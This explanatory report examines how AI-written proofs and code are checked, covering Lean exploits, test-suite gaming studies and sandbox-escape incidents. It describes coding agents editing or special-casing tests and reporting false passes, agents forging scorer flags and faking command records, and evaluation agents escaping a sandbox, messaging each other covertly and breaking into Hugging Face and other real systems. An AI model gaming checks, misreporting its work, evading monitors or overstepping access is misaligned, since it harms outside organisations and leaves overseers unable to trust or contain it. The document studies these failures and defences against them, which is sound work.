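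Max bet Thomas $256 that within a year, someone will post an AI-generated Lean proof of a seemingly important result that passes comparator and still takes experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. He reasons that AI companies increasingly use Lean in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model when its output passes a check, and that models trained this way tend to learn to cheat. He notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's researchers went looking for all the bugs they reported or whether some turned up because a model was cheating in training.

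Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms professionally, also expects more kernel bugs and more cheating, but he took the other side of the bet because he thinks people will notice. Lean lets an investigator examine a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit built to fool the kernel usually looks strange in at least one of them. For example, Lean's front end immediately rejects the bad definition from the Collatz proof when it is written as ordinary source code. He admits that Lean's inspection tools are only as capable as the people who use them. His argument also has little bearing on a training run, in which a model might submit millions of proofs that no person ever reads.

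### Cheating above the kernel

A model seldom needs a kernel bug to get an undeserved pass from Lean. If asked to prove the Collatz conjecture, it could change the statement to "1 = 1", keep the original name and prove the new statement. It could also add the conjecture as an axiom, then cite it. The kernel would be right to accept both files, since the first contains a valid proof of 1 = 1 and the second a valid deduction from its assumptions, but neither proves the conjecture.

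Böving gave such tricks as one reason for building comparator, because people kept posting them online and the developers could not correct every one by hand.

They also occur when companies train models to write proofs. The Meituan LongCat Team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, trained a 560-billion-parameter model partly by reinforcement learning, with Lean checking its proofs. The team found that a file could compile without errors and still fail to prove the original theorem. The model's code might alter the theorem, set up a special context that changed how Lean read the file, or add its own axioms. The team therefore added a check it calls legality detection, in which a separate program converts the original statement and the submitted code into syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, and rejects the submission if the two don't agree.

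This is the same kind of specification problem as the sorting program that always returns 1, 2, 3. "The file compiles" was too weak a requirement, and the training process rewarded whatever met it. Unlike a kernel bug, this problem has a straightforward remedy: someone sets the statement and the permitted axioms in advance, where the model cannot edit them, and a program checks the result against them. The LongCat team's check does this during training, and comparator does it for anyone who downloads a proof. Both still depend on the original statement being right.

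### Proving the wrong statement

Someone who writes the Collatz conjecture in Lean might forget to require that the starting number be positive. Lean's natural numbers include zero, which is even, and half of zero is zero, so the sequence starting at zero never reaches 1. The conjecture as written is therefore false, and a model could disprove it in a few lines. The proof would be valid, so even a perfect kernel would accept it. Comparator would also accept it, because the mistake is in the trusted file that states the conjecture.

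The same kind of mistake occurred in the example of the van's average speed, though Lean is a much more powerful checker. Such mistakes appear even in the problem collections researchers use to measure progress. When the LongCat team tested its model on five standard collections, it found that some of the official Lean statements did not match the problems they were meant to express, and that some of these might have no reasonable proof. The team replaced them with versions its own model had written. This may well have improved the collections, but it also means the model wrote some of the statements it was tested on.

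Models have become much better at writing formal statements, but they differ widely. On PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult university competition, the LongCat team gave each model eight attempts per problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced at least one acceptable statement for 46.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.5 for 93.5%. LongCat's model reached 98.1% with feedback from the checking tools. A statement counted as acceptable if it compiled and a language model judged that it meant the same as the original. Lean can check that a statement compiles, but it cannot prove that the language model's judgment is correct.

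A correct statement may also cover less than a reader assumes. *Who watches the watchers* describes an attempt to break a file-compression program with a Lean proof that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte restores the original. Over a weekend, a Claude agent ran more than 105 million tests on the program. It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is a success for the method. But it did find a way to make the program stop responding, which no theorem had addressed, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proofs had assumed to be correct.

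The same question applies to the largest collection of AI-written proofs so far. In October 2026 OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had worked on about four thousand problems. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. Kang and Kim (2026) note in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* that OpenAI built the catalogue of formal proofs on a version of Lean released after the summer's kernel fixes, and that the catalogue lists its review status as unchecked.

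One entry concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis says that all of the function's zeros, apart from a well-understood family, have real part exactly 1/2. The entry is a Lean version of a weaker claim, that no zero has real part greater than 7/8. Even this would be a major advance, since nobody had previously proved such a bound for any number below 1. OpenAI says this result was one of two that did not go through its standard production procedure.

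If the kernel is sound and accepts the proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. A mathematician who wants to rely on the result still has to read that statement and confirm that it defines the zeta function correctly, covers the whole region and doesn't assume something equivalent to the conclusion. This is far less work than checking the proof, because the statement may be only a few lines long. But each term in it has a definition, which may rest on further definitions, and some of these may be new and written by the same model. Max and Thomas recommend treating new definitions with the suspicion mathematicians usually reserve for new axioms.

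## Test suites as judges of AI-written code

A Lean theorem about a program can cover every possible input, but few programs have one. Most programmers rely on a test suite instead. Each test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the answer the test's author expects. Coding agents run these tests as they work, and people often accept the result after checking only that every test passed.

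### What a pass shows

Passing tests shows only that code gives the expected answers on the inputs tested. Suppose someone asks for a function that recognises leap years and supplies tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000. A function that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all three, but it also accepts 1900, which was not a leap year because century years must be divisible by 400. A function that only checks whether the year is 2000 or 2024 passes too.

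The expected answers also depend on how well the test's author understood the task. An author who thought that every fourth year was a leap year might add a test that counts 1900 as one, and every correct function would fail it.

A test suite is a checkable tool because anyone can rerun it. But it is not a sound checker, and its trusted base includes the test files, which the agent can often edit.

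### Tasks with no honest solution

It is hard to measure how often agents exploit this, because code that cheats passes the same tests as code that works. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that no honest solution can pass. The researchers took tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, and SWE-bench, where the agent must fix a reported bug in a real open-source project. They had a language model alter the tests to contradict the task description. One version changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. The other kept the correct test and added a second one that required a different answer to the same question. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered task whose tests still passed with the project's real fix or with no change to the code.

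The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer.

Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. In one task, a test required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrote one that counted as equal to any string. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once had a function count how often the test had called it, so it could return a different answer the second time.

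Cheating of this kind can make software less secure. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) describes an agent that removed a protection against session hijacking because an altered test required the removal, even though the task had said to keep the protection. The agent then reported that all tests passed. A person planted the adversarial error in Thompson's compiler, but here the agent under test chooses the error that gets past the check.

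Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the task's description. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These last three models noted the conflict in their reasoning 95% of the time but clearly disclosed it only 27% of the time.

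However, the instructions in this experiment asked the agent to follow the description but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. When the researchers added one sentence giving the description priority, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. Some of the original cheating may therefore have been a reasonable guess about what the user cared about. GPT-5's 54% can't be explained this way, since its instructions were explicit.

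Sonnet 5.5 did much worse in another experiment. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave it 90 LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed answer, and it cheated on 39 of them, always by writing a special case for the failing test. Opus 5.5 cheated on 5 of the same 90. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes from runs of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer have this problem. The Sonnet 5.5 result suggests that this is too optimistic. Cheating rates depend on the model, the tasks and the instructions.

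The effect of difficulty is also unclear. *Coding or Cheating?* found that more models tended to attempt cheating on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. These results may be compatible. A model has a reason to cheat when a task is too hard for it to solve honestly, but when no honest solution exists, an easier task may be easier to cheat on.

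### Visible and held-out tests

Most real test suites are incomplete rather than contradictory. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 30 programming tasks, ranging from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent received a description and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. The researchers kept a second set hidden, and its tests combined the features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test did both in a single query. The description called for such combinations, and a reference program passed both sets.

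They defined the *reward hacking gap* as the visible score minus the held-out score:

Δ = s_visible − s_held-out

One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 percentage points.

Visible scores were close to 100% for nearly every model, so only the held-out scores clearly distinguished good programs from bad ones. The gap between the two scores was larger for weaker models and grew with the size of the program. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), since some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways.

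The strongest current models do well on hidden tests even when they build large programs. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents built whole software projects from scratch, and GPT-6 Astra passed at least 96% of the hidden tests on each of 17 tasks. The smaller GPT-6 Sol passed every hidden test on several tasks but only 30% on one.

The most blatant exploit in SpecBench came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but the search procedure kept whichever version had the highest visible score.

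Deliberate exploits like this were rare. In the more typical case of the database, the agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking but say it was not deliberate. A large gap therefore shows that the visible score overstates the program's quality, but does not show that the agent meant to cheat.

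Writing better visible tests helped only sometimes. When the researchers added tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 on the C compiler task. Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap either.

### Correct code that fails

Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI had engineers screen for unfair tests in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of these tasks, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the solution. For example, one test requires a function called get_annotation, a name the task never mentions, so a correct fix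 that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task did not ask for.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited. It chose tasks that a model had failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. Models tend to pass tests that are too lenient, so the audit was unlikely to find those.

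OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by researchers judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the whole set), and a panel of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). From these results, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The reviewers examined only the flagged tasks, so they could have missed faults in the other 445. For 9.4% of the set, the problem that engineers chose most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass.

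OpenAI competes on these benchmarks and used its own models in the second audit, so an outside check is useful. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on LessWrong, presents an independent audit of the full set that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it leaves out tasks whose tests are merely too weak. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

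### How wrong code accumulates

A test suite that rarely accepts wrong code can still leave a surprising amount of it among the accepted work. Suppose agents propose 1,000 fixes, of which 10% are right, and the tests accept every right one and 1% of the wrong ones. The tests accept 100 right fixes and 9 wrong ones, so about 8% of the accepted fixes are wrong. In general, if a share p of the proposals is right and the tests accept a share f of the wrong ones, the wrong share of what they accept is

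(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f).

Tests that are too strict make this worse. If they also rejected half of the correct fixes, 9 of the remaining 59 fixes (15%) would be wrong.

Retrying has a larger effect. Suppose instead that an agent has 1,000 separate tasks and can solve 100 of them. Each attempt at the other 900 has an independent 1% chance of producing wrong code that passes the tests. The agent keeps trying each task until its code passes or it runs out of attempts.

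| Attempts allowed per task | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 86 | 46% |
| 100 | 571 | 85% |

The tests are as strong in the last row as in the first, and the agent is not trying to exploit them. An agent that reads the tests can get wrong solutions accepted much faster. If it could fit its code to the tests on half of the tasks it cannot solve, 450 of the 550 accepted solutions would be wrong after a single attempt.

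Real attempts are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect. Zhong and colleagues measured a mild version of this effect. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate across their models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory ones.

The pressure is much stronger in training, where a model may make an enormous number of attempts and learns from each pass. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward can stay reliable as the model improves, so developers have to keep improving their checks too. The team filtered out tasks whose instructions were unclear or did not match their tests, and it monitored the steps agents took to reach their solutions. With both measures, the share of tasks that its agents solved by hacking fell from 28.57%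 to 0.56% across three versions of SWE-bench, and the share they solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Monitoring the steps matters because a fix copied from the internet may look perfectly good.

Developers might also ask AI models to write the checks. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write programs to judge solutions to 222 tasks. These programs rejected 79.2–96.3% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1–70.2% of the valid ones. In the results the researchers analysed in detail, most wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected everything.

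GPT-6 Astra did best overall, accepting 67.4% of valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of invalid ones. If 100 out of 1,000 proposed solutions were right, a checker with those rates would accept 67 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so 42% of the accepted work would be wrong. The benchmark's invalid solutions included deliberate attacks, so the figure might be different for ordinary mistakes. People make mistakes with checkers too. Yin and colleagues had to discard 45 of their original 267 tasks because the existing checkers had faults, including one that counted skipped tests as passes.

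### Hiding the tests and recording the agent

The simplest defence is to hide the tests from the agent. When Zhong and colleagues did this, cheating fell almost to zero, though the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Read-only access restored the lost performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write special cases for the tests in their code.

Hidden tests work for much the same reason as the random list in Freivalds' check. It is hard to tailor an error to a test one cannot predict. But an agent may know a hidden test from its training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that looked almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required an option called edit_only, which the task did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. Hidden tests are also finite, so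 a program can pass every one and still be wrong on other inputs.

Clearer instructions can greatly reduce cheating. In one of Zhong and colleagues' experiments, stricter wording cut GPT-5's cheating on LiveCodeBench from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On SWE-bench, letting agents hand a faulty task to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had little effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Ghosh added single sentences to Sonnet 5.5's instructions on 60 tasks, where it had cheated 22 times without them. It cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told "This session is recorded", and once when told not to write special cases for tests. Its honest performance hardly changed.

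Such instructions work only if the model follows them, so Ghosh also kept the evidence out of the agent's reach. The agent worked in a sandbox, and a program outside it signed a record of every command. After the sandbox shut down, hidden tests ran on a copy of the code. In the main experiment, a language model reading the record caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs. Fixed rules applied to the same record caught only 27 of the cheats.

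The language model also caught all 55 from the agents' final reports alone, because every agent disclosed its special case when asked for a report. Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52 when they weren't asked for one. The record was more useful for showing what agents did along the way. In three runs, Sonnet changed the test file, ran the tests and restored the file with its next command, leaving no trace in the finished work. Ghosh also used a scripted agent to show that an agent could rewrite an editable transcript to hide misconduct from anyone who relied on the transcript, though Sonnet never tried this in 40 runs.

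All of Ghosh's tasks were single functions, and the model that judged the runs came from the same family as the agents. A perfect detection rate is unlikely on larger programs. The AI monitors that Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that its change was needed for compatibility with older versions.

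### Proving that the tests are wrong

SpecGuard looks for a contradiction between a task and its tests before any coding agent starts work. One model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a Lean program that behaves as the description requires. A second translates the tests into Lean. A third connects the two, and Lean's kernel then checks a proof that no function f can satisfy both:

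¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f)

For the leap-year task, the specification would return "no" for 1900, but the mistaken test required "yes". The kernel can evaluate both and confirm that they disagree, and the resulting proof is SpecGuard's certificate.

Biyani and Dvijotham tried this on 349 SWE-bench tasks with altered tests. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard flagged 57.0% of them, and 51.1% came with a certificate. It wrongly cleared 8.1% and returned no verdict on the rest. When a language model simply judged each task, it wrongly cleared 39.8%. But SpecGuard raised more false alarms, flagging 6.0% of the unaltered tasks, while the judge flagged 2.3%. The best detection rate was 72.8%, with Claude Fable 5. Of 22 real contradictions that the researchers collected from recent software projects, SpecGuard flagged nine, eight of them with certificates.

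A certificate proves only that the two Lean translations conflict. The researchers inspected 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful to the original task, 2 weak and 6 spurious. None of the wrong verdicts they traced came from Lean's proof checking. Most arose when a model matched the tests to the specification. In formal mathematics, the weak point is also outside the proof checker.

SpecGuard also treats the task description as correct and checks only for tests that contradict it. The original leap-year tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000 don't contradict the description, so SpecGuard would find no conflict to certify, even though a function that accepts every year divisible by 4 would still pass them.

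## Running code as both a check and an action: the Hugging Face incident

The simplest way to find out whether a leap-year function handles 1900 correctly is to run it. This is harmless because the function takes a year, returns yes or no, and changes nothing else. It also always gives the same answer for the same year. Programmers call such a function *pure*. Most useful programs have *side effects*, which are changes they make beyond returning a result, such as deleting files, spending money or sending data to other machines. Running one of these programs to see what it does also makes those changes.

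### Installing a package to see whether it is safe

Programmers share code in packages, and installing a package can run a script that its author wrote, often with all the permissions of the person installing it. Unlike a pure function, this script can have effects beyond the output it returns, and the installer may see only a single line reporting success, whatever else the script did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security company whose scanner routinely installed new Python packages to look for malware. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had published one of these packages during a test of its hacking skills. The scanner installed and ran the package to check it, and doing so also ran hidden code that sent the company's credentials to a place the model had set up. The model then used the credentials to get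 further into the company's systems.

Code execution can be either a checkable or an open-world tool, depending on the program. Anyone can confirm the result of a pure function by running it again. Rerunning a program that pays a bill might pay the bill twice, and the result of a program that contacts other machines depends on what those machines send back.

### What the evaluation was checking

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It used *ExploitGym* (2026), a set of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in popular software. In each task, the agent starts with an input that triggers a known flaw and must turn it into a working exploit, which lets it run unauthorized code. The agent proves it succeeded by returning a "flag", a piece of data that the target software protects.

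An agent cannot do these tasks without running code, so OpenAI used sandboxes. It also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the sandbox gave each agent a usable computer, while separate controls were supposed to keep the agent off the internet. An internal service supplied software packages so that agents would not need to contact public sites. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service and reached the internet through it.

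Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intrusion began with a malicious dataset that made the company's servers run the attacker's code while processing it. Here too, a routine step in handling someone else's material became an action. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of the company's data-processing workers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

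OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, but it had earlier warnings. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, and the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

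### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI invited three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were not supposed to communicate. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through the package service. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task.

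Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because the flaw they had to use could not produce a working exploit. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's impossible tasks were accidental, unlike those in ImpossibleBench, and these agents could do far more than edit a test file.

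Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to deceive the scorer. OpenAI's report describes the agents as trying to find solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by" learning how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. Many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal.

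As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check, so a forged flag would have passed. The flag was a poor certificate because an agent could produce it without doing the work. But a better certificate would not have prevented the attack, because even a strict check of what the agent submits does not cover what it does to other people's computers along the way.

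The conclusion about motive is less certain than the numbers. The researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. GPT-5.6 Sol also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, while an internal OpenAI research model powered the rest. The researchers could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked parts of the record of what they ran, though every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test.

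OpenAI later found similar behaviour in the internal model's training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could not see. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own version's, which is a sensible way to check a program. But it found a flaw in this setup, gained access to the library itself and copied it into its submission. The training process rewarded the copy, which made such behaviour more likely.

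### Anthropic's three cases

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Across six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations, including the security company with the scanner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they did not have to break out of anything. They treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

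The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into a comparison of three separate incidents.

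A command that is a harmless test on a sealed network can be a crime on an open one. An agent can try to connect to an outside machine, but it cannot prove by computation whether the machine that responds is real or simulated. So even if the agent's code is checkable, the safety of running it may depend on an open-world fact, such as whether the network is sealed.

### Finding an exploit and ruling one out

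OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the agents escaped. Kang and Kim argue that no amount of testing could have shown that it was secure, and they explain why using two kinds of statement from mathematical logic.

Let R(a, w) be a check that always finishes with a yes or a no, where a is a problem and w is a proposed answer. A *Σ1* ("sigma-one") statement has the form ∃w R(a, w), meaning that at least one w passes the check. A single passing w proves it. A *Π1* ("pi-one") statement has the form ∀w R(a, w), meaning that every w passes. A single failing w refutes it, but if there are infinitely many w, no finite list of passing ones can prove it.

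For computer security, Kang and Kim write Viol(P, x, s) when program P, run on input x for s steps, has done something forbidden. Anyone can check this by running P for s steps. The statement that P has an exploit is Σ1, because it says that some x and s give a violation. The statement that P is safe is Π1:

Safe(P) = ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

The statement that a theorem has a proof is Σ1, and a proof that Lean has checked is the example that establishes it. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI's attacking agents and its theorem-proving model worked in much the same way. In both cases, a model proposed candidates and a mechanical check kept those that succeeded. Finding a proof or an exploit settles the question. If the search finds no exploit, the program may be safe, or the search may not have reached the right input yet.

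Suppose a program deletes its user's files only when its input is one particular 64-bit number. A million random tests would have about a one in 18 trillion chance of finding that number, but an attacker who already knows it could trigger the deletion on the first attempt.

A more capable model can find more exploits, but Kang and Kim prove that it cannot remove this limit. They consider any search that tries a limited number of inputs on each program and reports "safe" if none causes a violation. Its "unsafe" reports are always right. If it wrongly cleared only finitely many programs, one could list them in a table and use it to correct the reports. The corrected search would then classify every program correctly as safe or unsafe.

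No such procedure can exist, because it would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given machine ever stops. For any machine e, one could write a program that harmlessly simulates e and does something forbidden once the simulation ends. This program is unsafe exactly when e stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for every machine. The search must therefore wrongly clear infinitely many unsafe programs.

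### How far the argument reaches

Real computers have limited memory, so the halting problem does not strictly apply to them. In principle, someone could check every state a machine can reach. Kang and Kim accept this but reply that a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, which for 300 bits is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The reply holds for whole computers but not for every program that runs on them. If a leap-year function only has to handle the years 1 to 9999, 9,999 tests are enough to show whether it is correct, because the function is pure. Testing every year once would not be enough for a function like Claude Sonnet 3.7's, which changed its answer on the second call.

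Turing's result also doesn't rule out a proof that one particular program is safe. Such a proof usually relies on an *invariant*, a property that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Suppose a payment program starts with $100 and makes a payment only if the remaining balance covers it. The balance isn't negative at the start and no permitted payment can make it negative, so the program can never overspend, however many payments anyone requests.

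The contrast between mathematics and security is also less sharp than Kang and Kim's title, *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, suggests. Fermat's Last Theorem is also a Π1 statement, because it is true only if none of infinitely many combinations of whole numbers satisfies a certain equation, and mathematicians have proved it. A proof of safety is likewise a single object that a checker can verify. Kang and Kim agree, and recommend that developers build the systems that contain agents so that those systems are proved safe before anyone uses them.

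Security is harder because the proof concerns a model of the machine. If the bank charges a $2 fee that the model of the payment program leaves out, the real account can go overdrawn while the proof remains valid. OpenAI's tests of its sandbox treated the package service only as a way to fetch packages, but the real service could also send other requests. Kang and Kim conclude that a proof based on the same assumption would have been correct and the agents would still have escaped. The proof would also depend on a sound proof checker, and Lean's kernel bugs show that soundness is not guaranteed.

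Undecidability explains the limits of testing in general better than it explains the two companies' failures. OpenAI's staff had seen agents misusing the package service on 27 June and let the run continue. At Anthropic, "this machine can reach the internet" was a Σ1 statement, so one successful connection would have proved it before the evaluation began.

### Limiting what a run can do

Kang and Kim explain that a sandbox replaces a claim about the program inside it with a claim that every way out passes through a guard, so the program itself may still be unsafe. The claim about the guard is easiest to check when there are few ways out, so the simplest precaution is to run code with no network connection.

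Cutting the connection rules out any task that needs a new package or a current web page, and a persistent agent may try to get around the restriction. On 8 May, in an OpenAI training run, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It spent a long time looking for another way and tried to break into the package service. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task, but it says that at the scale of its training it is hard to ensure every problem can be solved as intended. Anyone who cuts the connection therefore also has to find and remove the tasks that depend on it. Since the incident, OpenAI has limited its riskiest workloads to a cached internet service for specific purposes, a compromise similar to a list of approved services.

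Taking away credentials limits the damage if an agent gets out. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service, and agents used it to build their first message board and later to gain administrator rights. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends credentials that expire quickly and grant as little access as possible. Someone has to issue and renew these, and a long job may fail when one expires. This precaution also does little on an open network, where agents can find other people's credentials. One of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset.

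If a program deletes files on a disposable machine, the loss doesn't matter, because the operator destroys the machine after the run and starts the next one from a clean copy. Each fresh start takes time and computing power, and a long task loses any work the agent hasn't saved elsewhere. Saving work elsewhere brings back part of the risk, because what an agent saves can affect later runs. OpenAI ran each agent in its own container, but the package service outlasted the containers. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the service, and used them to regain administrator access.

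A programming language can prevent some effects before the code runs. In Haskell, for example, a function's type shows whether it may read files or use the network. If the type only allows the function to turn a year into a yes or no, the compiler rejects code that also opens a file, unless the programmer uses one of the language's explicit escape hatches. This puts the compiler and the language's runtime in the trusted base, and the function can still run forever. The larger problem is that most of the code agents use is in languages such as Python, which don't restrict effects this way. Rewriting that code would take a lot of work, and it would defeat the purpose of a test like ExploitGym, which is to attack real software as it is. Kang and Kim note that a compiler could have checked for "no escape" in July only if someone had written that requirement as a type or supplied a proof of it.

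The last option is to review what an agent wants to do, or what it has produced, before anything leaves the sandbox. This is trivial for a pure function that returns yes or no, but reviewing a large program requires understanding code that may behave differently outside the sandbox. OpenAI offers customers a mode in which a second model reviews any command that needs extra permissions. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. However, it delays every command it examines, and people have to deal with its false alarms.

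Reviewing a complex run after the fact can be very expensive. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days, or roughly $300 per transcript, and still could not check most of the analysis by hand. When Hugging Face began analysing more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face used an open model on its own machines instead.

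## Correct tool results that mislead the agent

An agent can also go wrong when its tool has no side effects and works correctly. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches 17,807 digitised historical documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. One of its tools finds documents by date. The database held 4,772 matches for 1920, but the tool fetched at most 20, and its output began "Found 20 document(s)". This line was accurate, but an agent could not tell from it that 4,752 more matches existed.

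The fault was in the *formatter*, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text the model reads. Jeffries found four kinds of formatter fault in this system and tested how much each one mattered.

### The same result in two wordings

Jeffries took real tool results and worded each in two ways. The "warped" wording left out or misstated information the code had, and the "clear" wording included it. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each answered a user's question from one wording or the other. Two models graded the answers against lists of forbidden claims that Jeffries had written in advance, and a person settled their disagreements.

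| Kind of fault | What the warped wording hid | Answers with unsupported claims, warped | Answers with unsupported claims, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The search covered only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness | The list stopped at 20 matches | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty | The page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance | The number identified a document, not a scanned page | 100% | 94% |

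Each percentage comes from 120 answers (eight cases, run five times with each of three models). The completeness figure starts lower because the grading allowed the true statement "the search returned 20".

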